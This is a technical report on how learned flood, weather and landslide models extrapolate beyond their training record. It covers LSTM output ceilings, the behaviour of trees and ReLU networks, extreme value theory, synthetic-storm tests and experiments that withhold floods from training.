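# How learned hazard models behave on extremes beyond their training record

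## What learned hazard models are, and what "beyond the record" means

A hazard model predicts a dangerous natural event, such as a flood, heatwave, windstorm or landslide, from measured conditions. For most of the history of forecasting, people built these models from physical laws, using equations for moving air, water draining through soil, or the forces on a slope. Over the past decade, learned models, which usually contain no such equations, have spread alongside them. A learned model is a flexible mathematical function with anywhere from a few dozen to many millions of adjustable numbers. Training tunes those numbers until the function reproduces a collection of past events, called the training record. Learned models now match or beat many physical models on average scores. But those averages come almost entirely from ordinary days, and the worst disasters are often larger than anything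 in the training record.

### River, weather and landslide models

Three choices define a learned model: its inputs, its target (the quantity it should predict) and its loss (the measure of prediction error that training reduces).

The standard model for river flow is the LSTM (long short-term memory network), a neural network with an internal memory. It steps through the past year one day at a time. Each day it takes in the weather averaged over the catchment, the land that drains to a given river gauge, and updates its memory, a list of numbers that can come to represent things like snowpack or wet soil. The predicted flow is a weighted sum of numbers read out from the memory after the last day. In *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025) trained an LSTM on 196 Swiss catchments. Its inputs were daily rain, minimum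 and maximum temperature, sunshine and the water held in snow, plus 22 fixed attributes of each catchment. Its target was each day's flow divided by the catchment's area, in millimetres per day, which lets flow be compared across rivers of different sizes and directly with rain.

The loss comes from the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, or NSE, which is also the usual score for river models:

NSE = 1 − Σ(predicted − observed)² / Σ(observed − mean observed)²

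A perfect prediction scores 1, and a model no better than predicting the river's average flow scores 0. Because the errors are squared, badly missing a flood lowers the score a lot. But large floods are rare, so the training data has few examples at the top of the range.

One remedy is to train a single model on many rivers. Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues (2024), in *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin*, found that LSTMs predict best when they train on all 531 catchments of a standard US dataset, whereas older river models do best when hydrologists tune them to one river at a time. Pooling rivers matters for extremes because a network that has fitted floods in wet catchments can use what it learned there when a dry one floods. It also raises the network's ceiling, the largest value it can output for any input.

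A river model can also output a range of possible flows. *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* (Cohen, Amira and colleagues, 2026) describes version 2 of Google's operational flood system, in which an LSTM outputs a probability distribution for each day's flow. The LSTM's likelihood loss falls as the distribution puts more probability on the flow that occurred. Part of the LSTM's rain input comes from GraphCast, a learned weather model, so GraphCast's errors can pass into the flow forecasts.

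A global AI weather model takes in the temperature, wind, humidity and pressure of the whole atmosphere, at every point of a grid and at many heights, and predicts the same quantities a few hours later, often six. To forecast ten days ahead, the model repeatedly takes its own output as the next input. Most such models train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ERA5 blends observations with a physics-based model, so physics influences the learned models only through the data. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, whose training data start in 1979 and in most cases stop at the end of 2017. Models of this type are usually trained to minimize squared error averaged over the globe.

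To map landslide susceptibility, analysts divide a region into cells or slopes and describe each one by its steepness, rock, soil, land cover and sometimes the rain of a particular storm. A model then predicts whether an inventory of past landslides shows a slide there. Common methods are logistic regression, random forests (which combine many decision trees) and neural networks. The usual loss for a neural network or a logistic regression is cross-entropy, −log *p* where a slide happened and −log(1 − *p*) where it did not, with *p* the predicted probability. A confident wrong prediction therefore raises the loss far more than a hesitant one. Because the output always lies between 0 and 1, the test for landslides is whether the ranking of slopes still holds under rain, or in terrain, that the inventory does not cover, rather than whether the model can output a larger number than before.

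### Physics-based, conceptual and hybrid models

A physics-based weather model, such as ECMWF's high-resolution forecast (HRES), makes its forecast by solving the equations of atmospheric motion step by step. These equations apply to a record-breaking day as they do to any other. But physics-based models still have tuned parts. GloFAS, the global flood warning system that ECMWF helps to run, uses a river model whose parameters need fitting to measured flows. For rivers without gauges, the system borrows parameters from similar "donor" catchments (Taccari, Tazi and colleagues, 2026, *AIFL*).

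Conceptual models are simpler. They treat a catchment as a handful of linked water stores, such as snow, soil and groundwater. Rain fills the stores, each store releases water at a rate that depends on how full it is, and the total amount of water is conserved. A few parameters per catchment, such as the capacity of the soil store, are fitted to past flows. Such models have been less accurate than LSTMs for years, but the gap may be closing. Xia (2026), in *From hydrological laws to catchment models*, used AI agents to help refine a conceptual model, which ended up with fourteen internal states and 35 parameters per catchment. On 505 Australian catchments not used to develop it, its median NSE was 0.778, against 0.762 and 0.753 for two LSTMs. It also scored slightly higher than the LSTMs in the United States and about the same in Britain, though averages over three LSTMs still scored slightly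 higher than the matching average of Xia's models. These scores cover all days in the test years, so they are weak evidence of how the models perform in record floods.

A hybrid model puts a learned part inside a physical or conceptual one. In the version that Baste and colleagues used, an LSTM outputs 210 parameters every day, which drive sixteen copies of a conceptual model called HBV. The forecast is the average of the sixteen outflows after a short routing step. HBV conserves water, so it must account for any extra rain, which is the main reason to expect hybrids to cope better with extremes. It is less clear how much of their accuracy comes from the physics. Xia cites earlier work in which sixteen copies of HBV with fixed parameters scored 0.71 and one copy scored 0.63, and other work in which hybrids performed almost as well with deliberately damaged model structures as with sound ones.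 A network that can compensate for wrong physics on ordinary days may not do so during an extreme event.

### Return periods, single forecasts and ensembles

Engineers describe the rarity of an event by its return period. A 100-year flood is one whose level has a 1% chance of being exceeded in any given year, so the chance of at least one over thirty years is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. The largest flood on record at a site may be larger or smaller than the 100-year flood.

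Few rivers have a hundred years of measurements, so the 100-year flood level is an estimate. *Hapi* (2026), a paper on a neural network for river forecasting, takes its flood thresholds from GloFAS, whose developers fitted a Gumbel distribution, a standard curve for yearly maxima, to the years 1979 to 2022. The level with return period *T* is then *μ* − *β* ln(−ln(1 − 1/*T*)), where *μ* and *β* set the curve's position and spread. Return periods of 100 and 500 years are about 2.3 and 11 times the length of that 44-year record. A score for "100-year floods" therefore compares a model with a threshold that others extrapolated.

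A deterministic forecast gives one value for each place and time. An ensemble forecast is a set of such forecasts, called members, each describing a possible future. The share of members above a threshold serves as the forecast probability of exceeding it. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, IFS-ENS, has 50 members.

How an extreme appears in a forecast depends partly on the forecast's form. Suppose that next Friday's high is equally likely to be 36 °C or 42 °C, and that the local record is 41 °C. The single number with the lowest expected squared error is 39 °C, so a model that has learned to minimise squared error will forecast 39 °C, which is below the record. A good ensemble will put about half its members above 41 °C. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the record* that a model can make low forecasts of this kind without failing to extrapolate. HRES also gives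 one value, but it comes from one physically possible future, not an average over many.

A forecast is calibrated if events happen as often as its probabilities imply. For example, a gale should occur on about one in ten of the days when the forecast probability of a gale is 10%. (Hydrologists also use "calibration" for fitting a model's parameters, which this report calls "tuning".) Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful, since repeating the long-run frequency every day achieves it. Calibration within the record also does not guarantee calibration beyond it. A forecast that simply reuses the frequencies in past data gives any unprecedented value a probability of zero. Because such values are rare, checking whether a model does better requires data from a great many places and days.

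### Four meanings of "outside the training data"

The loosest label for an unfamiliar event is "out of distribution", meaning unlike the training data. It covers at least four different situations.

An event is beyond the local record if its value is higher or lower than any in the training data for that place. Zhang and colleagues apply this test separately to each grid cell and calendar month, so a mild January day can set a heat record.

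An event can also lie beyond the maximum of the whole training set, which is much harder to exceed when a model has trained on many places. The largest flow in the Swiss training data of Baste and colleagues was 183 mm per day, in the Chli Schliere stream during the floods of August 2005. When they added the US catchments, the maximum rose to 299 mm per day, from the Medina River in Texas. A flow of 200 mm per day in an Alpine stream would therefore exceed everything in the Swiss data but fall within the range of the combined data. If a model trained on the combined data predicts such a flood well, it may be using what it learned in Texas, a process called translocation.

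An event can lie outside the convex hull of the training inputs, which is the smallest region without dents that contains all the training points. With two variables, the hull has the shape of a rubber band stretched around the plotted points. A point outside it may be a new combination of values that each fall within the range seen in training.

Finally, the relation between inputs and outcome can change while the inputs look normal. After a wildfire strips a hillside or a new dam holds back a river, the same rain has a different effect. Switching to a different source of weather data can also change the relation. Taccari and colleagues built a river model for daily use at ECMWF, where it would run on weather forecasts. The long historical record consists of reconstructed weather, whose errors differ from those of forecasts, so 50 mm of rain in one source does not imply the same river flow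 as 50 mm in the other. They trained the model on four decades of reconstructed weather and then briefly on real forecasts, which worked better than training on forecasts alone. Physics-based and conceptual models are also vulnerable to changed relations when their tuned parameters describe a landscape that no longer exists.

These meanings can conflict even at a single place. Zhang and colleagues plot temperature against wind speed for every August in the training data at one grid cell in California. They draw a box bounded by the lowest and highest value of each variable, and a hull around the points. In an invented example with round numbers, the temperature in those Augusts ran from 12 to 41 °C, the wind ran from 0 to 9 metres per second, and the hottest hours were always calm.

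| A new August hour | Beyond the local record | Beyond the maximum anywhere | Outside the local hull | Changed relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 °C, wind 3 m/s | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 39 °C, wind 8 m/s | No | No | Yes | No |
| Hotter than any place on Earth in the data, wind 3 m/s | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 25 °C, wind 4 m/s, after farmers upwind stop irrigating | No | No | No | Yes |

The hull always fits inside the box, so every local record is also outside the local hull. An hour can also be outside the hull without breaking any record, like the hot and windy hour in the second row. The hour in the last row looks normal, but wet fields cool the air, so without irrigation the same weather now leads to a hotter next day than it did in the training years.

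The hull is an appealing test with two variables but stops being informative with many, as Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argued in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*. They start from a theorem about *N* points drawn uniformly at random from a ball in *d* dimensions. As *d* grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull of the others goes to zero unless *N* exceeds roughly 2^(*d*/2)/*d*. At 100 dimensions, that is about 11 trillion points. The Swiss river network uses 1,825 weather values for each prediction (five variables over 365 days), and its ten training years contain only about 700,000 such examples. River weather isn't spread evenly through a ball, so the theorem gives only a rough sense of how many examples would be needed.

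Real data behave in much the same way. Balestriero and colleagues took a million training images and described each by some of the features computed by a trained network. The hull of these images contained 90% of new images with ten features, 26% with twenty and 1% with thirty. Real data often follow a few underlying patterns, but if those patterns curve through many dimensions, the hull has to span all of those dimensions, and the number of points needed still grows very quickly.

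Networks classify such images well, so being outside the hull does not by itself mean that a model will fail. Hulls are also impractical to compute in many dimensions, so Zhang and colleagues use the box instead. They count an event as out of distribution only if at least one variable goes beyond its own past range. That is a sensible choice, but they look for records in the weather on the day being forecast. A five-day forecast starts from the weather five days earlier, which may have been unremarkable. Similarly, a record flood can follow moderate rain on soaked ground. An unprecedented outcome can therefore come from ordinary inputs, and a model may handle unprecedented inputs better or worse than unprecedented outcomes.

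### Why records fall more often now

In a stable climate, new records would become rarer over time. If the years are independent and statistically alike, each of *n* years is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance that the latest one sets a record is 1/*n*, or 5% in the twentieth year and 1% in the hundredth. A century of measurements should contain about five records.

Warming breaks this rule. *Record-breaking extremes in a warming climate* (Fischer, Bador and colleagues, 2025) compares the observed number of records with the number expected in a stable climate. In 2016–2024, all-time daily heat records over land were about four times as frequent as expected. Records for the wettest day were more than 40% above expectation, although rainfall data are less certain, and cold records were at most half as common as expected. *How climate change is fuelling record-breaking extreme weather*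 (Fischer, 2025) reports that the hottest five-day spell of the year in the Pacific Northwest set a new record 14 times within 75 years, far more than would be expected without warming.

The number of new heat records depends more on the speed of warming relative to normal year-to-year swings than on the temperature reached. In the climate simulations that Fischer and colleagues reviewed, heat records late this century are about sixteen times as frequent as in a stable climate under a high-emission path, but only about three times as frequent under a low one, which is below today's rate. Rainfall has a long upper tail, so the margins by which new records beat old ones tend to grow over time even without warming, and Fischer finds it unsurprising when a downpour exceeds the previous record by 20 to 50%.

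A learned model's training record ends on a fixed date, and each year after that the climate moves further from the one the model learned. The thresholds that define return periods become outdated in the same way, because they are calculated as if the years used to fit them were interchangeable.

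## Why some networks cannot predict above a fixed limit

When the weather goes beyond the training record, a learned model's prediction depends largely on the model's mathematical form. The form of the LSTMs that hydrologists commonly use for rivers puts an upper limit on their forecasts, however much rain falls.

### The ceiling of an LSTM

The ceiling follows from the last steps of the network's calculation, as Kratzert and colleagues show. An LSTM's memory is a list of cells, each holding one number, *c*. Every day the network updates each cell and then reads a value *h* from it:

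*c*(today) = *f* × *c*(yesterday) + *i* × *g*

*h* = *o* × tanh(*c*(today))

The letters *f*, *i* and *o* stand for gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recalculates each day from the weather and the previous day's *h* values. The forget gate *f* sets how much of the old memory stays, the input gate *i* sets how much of the day's new signal *g* gets in, and the output gate *o* sets how much of the cell is read out. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. It is steep near zero and then flattens, so tanh(1) is 0.76 and tanh(3) is 0.995. The signal *g* is also the output of a tanh.

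Since *h* is a number between 0 and 1 multiplied by a number between −1 and 1, it also lies between −1 and 1. The forecast is a weighted sum of the *h* values plus a constant, the bias *b*:

forecast = *b* + *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ

A term in this sum is largest when *h* has the same sign as its weight and reaches a size of 1, and the term then equals the absolute value of the weight. The forecast therefore cannot exceed

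ceiling = *b* + |*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|

A network with three cells, weights of 2, −1.5 and 0.5, and a bias of 1 cannot forecast above 1 + 2 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 5, which would need *h* values of 1, −1 and 1. This limit is in standardised units, because modellers usually subtract the mean flow from the training targets and divide by the standard deviation. If the mean is 2 mm per day and the standard deviation is 5 mm per day, the limit is 2 + 5 × 5 = 27 mm per day. The forecast would be below 27 mm per day whether the storm brought 100 mm or 1,000 mm of rain.

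In practice, the highest forecast may be much lower than the ceiling, because the cells do not move independently. If heavy rain pushes all three cells towards 1, the second cell lowers the forecast because its weight is negative, and the sum approaches 1 + 2 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, or 12 mm per day.

Nothing limits the weights during training. If the training data contain large floods, training can reduce the loss by raising the weights, which is how pooling rivers raises the ceiling. Kratzert and colleagues compared their joint model of 531 US catchments with 531 LSTMs, each trained on a single catchment. In ten years of test data, only 10 daily flows were above the joint model's ceiling, while more than 6,000 were above the ceiling of the single-catchment model for their river. Some of this gap may come from network size, since the joint model had 256 cells and the single-catchment models had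 between 8 and 32. With random weights, a bigger network has a higher ceiling because there are more absolute values to add up. Klotz, Baste and colleagues (2025), in *The relationship between theoretical maximum prediction limits of the LSTM*, point out that training complicates this relationship, and set out to compare trained with untrained networks.

The derivation covers networks that output a single number. A network that outputs a probability distribution can assign some probability to flows of any size. But if it calculates the distribution's centre and spread from the same bounded *h* values, the median forecast and every other fixed percentile still have upper limits.

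### Trees flatten and ReLU networks straighten

Regression trees have a stricter limit. A tree sorts the training examples into groups through yes-or-no splits, such as whether the day's rain exceeded 60 mm, and predicts the average outcome of the new example's group. A storm larger than any in the training data falls into the same group as the largest past storms and gets the same prediction. Shen and Meinshausen (2023) explain in *Engression* that tree methods, including random forests, therefore typically give a constant prediction beyond the data. These methods never predict a value outside the range of the training targets. Shen and Meinshausen add that this can be an advantage in some applications because it rules out absurd values. It also prevents a flood model from predicting a flood larger than any in its training data.

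Many other neural networks use the ReLU function, which returns zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. Because ReLU never levels off, these networks' predictions have no fixed upper limit. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that the output of a two-layer ReLU network approaches a straight line as the input moves away from the origin in any fixed direction. The difference between their slopes shrinks in proportion to one over the distance. The proof assumes infinitely wide networks trained in infinitely small steps, but ordinary networks of various depths and widths behaved the same way in the paper's experiments. Just outside the training range, a straight line fitted their predictions with an R² above 0.99.

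If floods keep growing with rain, a prediction that rises in a straight line is better than one that levels off, but it may still have the wrong slope or miss a curve. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, ReLU networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. But they extrapolated linear functions if the training data covered all directions around the origin. Errors were much larger when some inputs were only positive in the training data or when one input never varied.

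Xu and colleagues also tried other functions in place of ReLU. Networks built on tanh extrapolated well only when the true relation was a tanh curve and the training data covered enough of it. This suggests choosing a network whose form resembles the process. An LSTM contains many functions that level off, so it suits processes that level off too. Baste and colleagues expect this to do no harm at low flows, where rivers naturally level off, but there is less reason to expect floods to do the same.

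### Assumptions that allow extrapolation

Data from inside a range cannot by themselves determine what happens outside it. Shen and Meinshausen cite a proof that two neural networks can agree perfectly on one set of inputs and differ sharply on a wider set. Any guarantee beyond the data therefore requires an added assumption, and statisticians have worked out which guarantees follow from several such assumptions.

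The oldest comes from extreme value theory and concerns a single quantity, such as the flow of one river. For most commonly used probability distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high threshold *u* approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(excess greater than *x*) = (1 + *γx*/*σ*)^(−1/*γ*)

Here *σ* sets the scale of the excesses and *γ* sets how quickly large ones become rare. When *γ* is zero, the formula becomes a simple exponential decay. A positive *γ* gives a heavier tail, and a negative one implies a largest possible value. If values exceed *u* with probability *p*ᵤ, the level that they exceed with a smaller probability *p* is

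level = *u* + (*σ*/*γ*) × [(*p*ᵤ/*p*)^*γ* − 1]

Suppose that a river's flow exceeds 20 mm per day on 1% of days and that *σ* is 8. The flow it exceeds on average one day in a hundred years is about 67 mm per day if *γ* is 0, 84 if *γ* is 0.1, and 110 if *γ* is 0.2. This flow therefore depends heavily on *γ*, which is hard to estimate from a few decades of floods. The Gumbel curve that GloFAS's developers fitted to yearly maxima corresponds to a *γ* of 0.

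Extreme value theory in this form says how often large flows occur. A forecaster needs something else, namely the flow that will follow a particular storm. Buriticá and Engelke (2024), in *Progression*, extend the theory to relations between an input and an outcome. Their method first moves both variables to a common scale, on which each value reflects how rare it is, and uses the generalised Pareto formula for values near and beyond the edge of the data. The key assumption is that the relation becomes simple at the edge of the data on this new scale, however complicated it is in the middle. For large *x*, the median outcome is approximately

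*ax* + *bx*^*β*

with *a* between −1 and 1 and *β* at least 0 but below 1, so that the first term comes to dominate. The method fits this formula near the edge, continues it outwards, and converts the result back to the original units, where it may curve steeply. Buriticá and Engelke prove that the assumption holds for a broad class of relations with random noise added to the outcome. They also prove that, as the threshold for "the edge" rises, the relative error goes to zero over a range that extends well beyond the data. In one version of the method, a random forest makes the predictions inside the data and the formula takes over outside, which beat an ordinary random forest in simulations.

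Engression, the method that Shen and Meinshausen propose, assumes that noise is added to the input, so that *Y* = *g*(*X* + noise). The usual model adds it to the outcome, *Y* = *g*(*X*) + noise, and outcomes measured at inputs up to 100 then carry no information about *g* above 100. To see how noise in the input changes this, suppose that *X* is the rain at one gauge and that the catchment as a whole receives somewhat more or less. If the gauge never recorded over 100 mm but the catchment sometimes received 120 mm, the flow record already contains the river's response to 120 mm. This information lies in the spread of the outcomes and is lost if a model learns only the average, so engression trains a network to reproduce the whole distribution. The guarantee for extrapolation requires *g* to be strictly increasing or strictly decreasing, and more noise helps because it reaches further beyond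 the measured inputs.

Both assumptions could fail for floods. If soil across a catchment fills up only at 150 mm of rain and the record stops at 120 mm, even the largest recorded storms will give no sign of the jump in runoff above 150 mm. The theory also mostly covers a single input, but a river LSTM has thousands. Buriticá and Engelke handle several inputs by assuming that their effects add up, which does not allow heavy rain to matter more on wet ground. The theory behind engression is also mainly for one input, although the method can take many.

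Conceptual and hybrid models rely on another kind of assumption, which is built into their water stores.

### Synthetic storms over Switzerland

Baste and colleagues tested how much these differences matter in realistic river models by feeding them hypothetical storms. They trained five LSTMs with 64 cells each on the 196 Swiss catchments, with data from 1995 to 2005, and averaged their forecasts. They compared the LSTMs with the HBV hybrid. On ordinary test data the LSTMs did better, with a median NSE of 0.84 against 0.79.

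The storms were estimates by MeteoSwiss, the national weather service, of how much rain falls at its stations in one to five days at return periods of up to 300 years. Baste and colleagues selected 25 catchments with a station inside them or within 2.5 km. In each, they picked days in the test years, 2010 to 2015, whose rain was in the top 0.5%, which gave 201 events. They replaced the measured rain, between 34 and 139 mm, with the estimated one-, three- or five-day storm for return periods of 50, 100 and 300 years. They spread the rain of the longer storms evenly across the days and kept all other inputs as measured. With the measured rain, the LSTMs were more accurate than the hybrid on these events.

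The LSTMs' average ceiling was 73 mm per day, far below the 183 mm per day in their own training data. Sixty-six days in the training data, about 0.01% of the total, had flows above this ceiling, so the networks could not have reproduced those floods even if given the same weather again. Training had used each of these days twenty times without raising the weights enough. Baste and colleagues could not isolate the reason. Fitting so few days does little to reduce a squared error summed over hundreds of thousands of mostly ordinary days. Measurements of extreme rain and flow are also noisy, and big floods may involve different processes from everyday flows, such as water running over the surface instead of through the soil. Fitting big floods could also take up cells that the network needs for common conditions.

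The highest flow the LSTMs produced was lower still, at 60 mm per day. It came from a storm of 304 mm in one day in the Magliaso-Ponte catchment in southern Switzerland. Baste and colleagues then tried rainfall of 1,000 mm per day for three and for five days, and the predicted flow still did not exceed 60 mm per day. Five such days bring more rain than the wettest year on record anywhere in Switzerland.

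The flattening was clearest in the three events with the most runoff. From the 50-year to the 300-year storm, rain increased by 39%, the LSTMs' peak flow by 6% and the hybrid's by 51%. Across the strongest event in each of the 25 catchments, the increases were 43% for rain, 25% for the LSTMs and 48% for the hybrid. In catchments where little rain turns into runoff, the LSTMs often predicted more flow than the hybrid, and they showed little flattening because their predictions were far below the limit. The two models agreed more closely on the three-day storms, and more closely still on the five-day ones.

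Comparing short and long storms helps locate the problem inside the network. Baste and colleagues counted a cell as saturated when its tanh had an absolute value above 0.9. With one-day storms, between about 41% and 75% of cells were saturated, and the share barely changed as the storms grew, even at 1,000 mm. With three-day storms, it rose substantially. The update equation explains part of this. In one day, the new signal can add less than 1 to a cell, however much rain falls, because both *i* and *g* have a size below 1. A cell that starts near zero therefore cannot get much past tanh(1), or 0.76, on the first day. Baste and colleagues also found that, for most one-day storms, the input gate kept the rain signal from reaching the cells or the forget gate discarded most of what they already held.

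The LSTM inside the hybrid also saturates, so the HBV parameters it outputs hardly change as the storm grows. But the rain goes directly into HBV's stores, which release water in proportion to their contents, so flow rises almost linearly with rain. The hybrid has no fixed upper limit, and its highest output was 144 mm per day.

### Judging a forecast when nothing was observed

No one measured a flood after these storms, so Baste and colleagues had to judge the forecasts against hydrological theory. They used the runoff coefficient, the share of a storm's rain that becomes river flow. As a storm grows, more of the catchment becomes saturated, so the coefficient should rise or at least not fall. In the catchments that produce the most runoff, the LSTMs' coefficient fell, and their curve of flow against rain bent downwards instead of upwards.

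This standard is reasonable, but it favours the hybrid, which has nearly proportional flow built in. The hybrid also falls short of the full expectation, because its curve is straight rather than bending upward. Baste and colleagues accept that real catchments can sometimes respond less than proportionally, and they leave open whether either model matches what the rivers would do. Experiments that withhold real floods from training can test this against measurements.

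The storms were unusual in more than their size. Rain at a single station can be far more intense than the average over a catchment, and the models had trained on averages. Temperature, sunshine and snow stayed as they were on the original day, so the network received combinations of weather that may never occur, which could explain some of its odd behaviour. The ceiling, however, depends only on the trained weights, and real flows exceeded it.

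### Attempts to raise the limit

Baste and colleagues also tested several remedies. The flows in the table are in mm per day.

| Model | Training data | Ceiling | Highest output in the synthetic storms | Largest flow in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 64 cells | Switzerland | 73 | 60 | 183 |
| LSTM, 256 cells | Switzerland | 120 | 75 | 183 |
| LSTM, 256 cells | Switzerland and US | 194 | 110 | 299 |
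| LSTM, 64 cells, new loss | Switzerland | 101 | No matching rise | 183 |
| sLSTM, 64 cells | Switzerland | 66 | Lower than the standard LSTM's | 183 |
| Hybrid | Switzerland | None | 144 | 183 |

Adding cells and training on more varied rivers both helped. The network with both changes had a ceiling above the largest Swiss flood, but its highest output was still well short of that flood, and its response to growing storms flattened. So a network's ceiling is a poor guide to the largest flood it will predict.

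The new loss added 0.2 times the square of the single largest error to the usual squared error. It raised the ceiling, but the forecasts in the synthetic storms didn't rise to match, and the median NSE fell from 0.84 to 0.75. Training on extremes alone isn't a good answer either, since Heudorfer and Loritz (2026), in *Is smart sampling helping to train more efficent deep learning model*, found that it did worse than other ways of reducing the training data. In the same study, removing catchments substantially limited how well the network generalised, which is consistent with the case for varied rivers.

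Changing the network's internal functions was harder. When Baste and colleagues replaced the tanh that produces *h* with a function that never levels off, training became unstable. They then tried the sLSTM, a newer design whose exponential input gate can grow without limit. To keep the numbers manageable, the sLSTM divides each cell by a running total of its gates. This makes the cell a weighted average of past signals, each between −1 and 1, so *h* has the same bounds as before and the network has the same kind of ceiling. The sLSTM's ceiling was lower than the standard LSTM's, and its median NSE was 0.78.

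None of these variants altered the output layer, where the ceiling arises. One simple change would be to predict the logarithm of flow. In the three-cell example, if log flow had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, the ceiling would be e^7.5, or about 1,800 mm per day, which no river would reach. But errors would grow with the flow, since a forecast 0.5 too high in log units is 65% too high in millimetres. A new output layer also would not open the gates that kept the rain out of the cells. A network can also underpredict without any hard ceiling, and researchers have inferred such a "soft cap" in AI weather models from the models' errors on record-breaking days.

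### A synthetic catchment with known physics

Another way around the lack of observations is to test models on an imaginary catchment whose physics are known. *HydroTuring* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces 37 automated tests of whether river and land models obey physical laws. Most of them use one imaginary catchment of 250 square kilometres, whose soil can hold 320 mm of water, under randomly generated weather. One test multiplies the largest storm by 2, 5 and 10. The model passes if the flow never decreases as the storm grows and if between 10% and 105% of the added rain runs off.

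Li and colleagues ran the test on publicly released weights from the family of LSTMs behind Google's global flood forecasts. The LSTM turned 35 mm of the 526 mm of added rain into runoff, or 7%. A simple model that conserves water exactly turned between 56% and 100% into runoff, depending on the generated weather. Even completely dry soil could hold only 320 mm, so at least 206 mm had to go elsewhere, and little of it could evaporate during a storm. To check that the test would catch a faulty model, they also built one that never lets flow exceed 25 mm per day. It turned between 1% and 22% of the added rain into runoff, a range that includes the LSTM's 7%. The LSTM also handled drought poorly, with river flow staying at about 0.3 mm per day through two years without rain instead of declining.

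The hybrid in the benchmark, another network built around HBV, passed the storm test. This supports the Swiss finding that a physical core keeps flow rising with rain. But a physical core does not ensure that the rest of the model's behaviour makes sense. In one run the hybrid produced 10,040 mm of runoff from 8,686 mm of rain. Li and colleagues also tested a network that conserves water by design, using five versions saved at different stages of training. All five balanced their water budgets almost exactly, but in one, doubling a storm increased runoff by 1.17 times the extra rain, which means the larger storm also released water the catchment already held.

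Models built on physical equations also failed tests. Across the benchmark, 22 process-based models passed 76% of the tests that applied to them, and seven learned or hybrid models passed 74%. One test checks the water balance of each storm, with rain scaled up towards 100-year amounts. The conceptual model XAJ failed it in 133 of 1,316 storms, although its balance over the full record was within the limit.

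The LSTM's 7% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the imaginary catchment is unlike the rivers the network trained on. Li and colleagues had to fill in missing inputs, such as radiation and air pressure, and set the catchment's attributes to either averages or values calculated from the first year of generated weather. They acknowledge that such a test can't always distinguish a violation of physics from a model running far outside its training data. The results can also depend heavily on these choices of input. In an early trial of the hybrid, changing one attribute that described the seasons and that the test did not specify reversed two results.

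## Experiments that withhold the largest events from training

Researchers remove the largest events from the record, retrain the model from scratch, and test it on the events they removed. Because these events really happened, researchers can measure the model's error on events beyond its training record, which they can't do with imaginary storms.

A river LSTM uses a year of weather for each prediction, so the inputs for a withheld flood reach back into the previous year, and researchers have to drop that year from training as well. Removing data also shrinks the training set, which could hurt the model by itself, so a good experiment includes a control with the same amount of ordinary data removed from its training set. Networks that start training from different random weights give different forecasts, so the experiment also needs more than one network of each kind.

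Forecasters train their models on every flood on record, so an operational model would probably do better on the withheld floods than the model in the experiment. The withheld floods stand in for a future flood that exceeds the full record by a similar margin.

### A test first designed for tuned models

Hydrologists devised tests of this kind for conceptual models long before they used LSTMs. Klemeš (1986), in *Operational testing of hydrological simulation models*, proposed a hierarchy of tests, with harder tests for models that face harder tasks. In the simplest, hydrologists tune a model on one period and test it on another. In the differential split-sample test, the two periods have contrasting climates. To test a model for use in a wetter future, for example, they would tune it on dry years and test it on wet ones. Further tests apply the model to a neighbouring catchment, with or without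 a change of climate. Klemeš considered these tests a modest requirement, since a model that passes may still be inadequate.

Conceptual models need such tests because their parameters are fitted to past flows. In a run of dry years the soil store may never fill, so the measured flows hardly constrain its capacity, and a wrong value causes no visible error until a very wet year. Vormoor notes that tuning on periods with contrasting weather can produce different best-fit parameters for the same catchment.

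Evidence on whether learned models cope worse than conceptual ones is mixed. Behfar, Booij and Nourani compared two conceptual models with an older type of AI model and a deep learning model, and the conceptual models did better when the training and test periods contrasted. The amount of training data may explain part of the disagreement. Staudinger, Herzog and colleagues (2025) found that process-based models did better than data-driven ones on small datasets but stopped improving sooner as the data grew.

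### Withheld floods in the United States

Recent work on floods starts from an experiment by Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*. They tested a common worry among hydrologists, that learned models become unreliable in extreme events while models built on physical understanding do not. For each of 498 US catchments, they fitted a statistical curve to between 26 and 116 years of annual peak flows and used it to estimate the return period of each year's largest flood. They trained only on years whose largest flood had a return period of five years or less, and tested on years between 1996 and 2014 whose largest flood had a longer return period.

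Frame and colleagues compared two learned models, a standard LSTM and a version that conserves water by design, with the conceptual Sacramento model and the physics-based National Water Model of NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency. They tuned the Sacramento model to each catchment separately, using the same restricted years. They could not retune the National Water Model, which had a slight advantage because NOAA had tuned it on the years 2009 to 2013 without leaving out large floods.

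The table compares the test on withheld flood years with an ordinary test, in which every model except the National Water Model trained on all years from 1981 to 1995. All values are medians across catchments, and the bias is the error in the highest 2% of flows.

| Model | NSE, ordinary test | NSE, withheld flood years | High-flow bias, ordinary test | High-flow bias, withheld flood years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
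| LSTM | 0.71 | 0.81 | −7% | −17% |
| Mass-conserving LSTM | 0.72 | 0.77 | −13% | −24% |
| Sacramento | 0.63 | 0.66 | −16% | −31% |
| National Water Model | 0.63 | 0.67 | −13% | −20% |

Flows vary more in wet years, which makes the denominator of the NSE larger, so the higher NSE in flood years does not mean that floods are easier to predict. For the same reason, it is better to compare models within a column than between columns. Every model underestimated the highest flows, the LSTM least.

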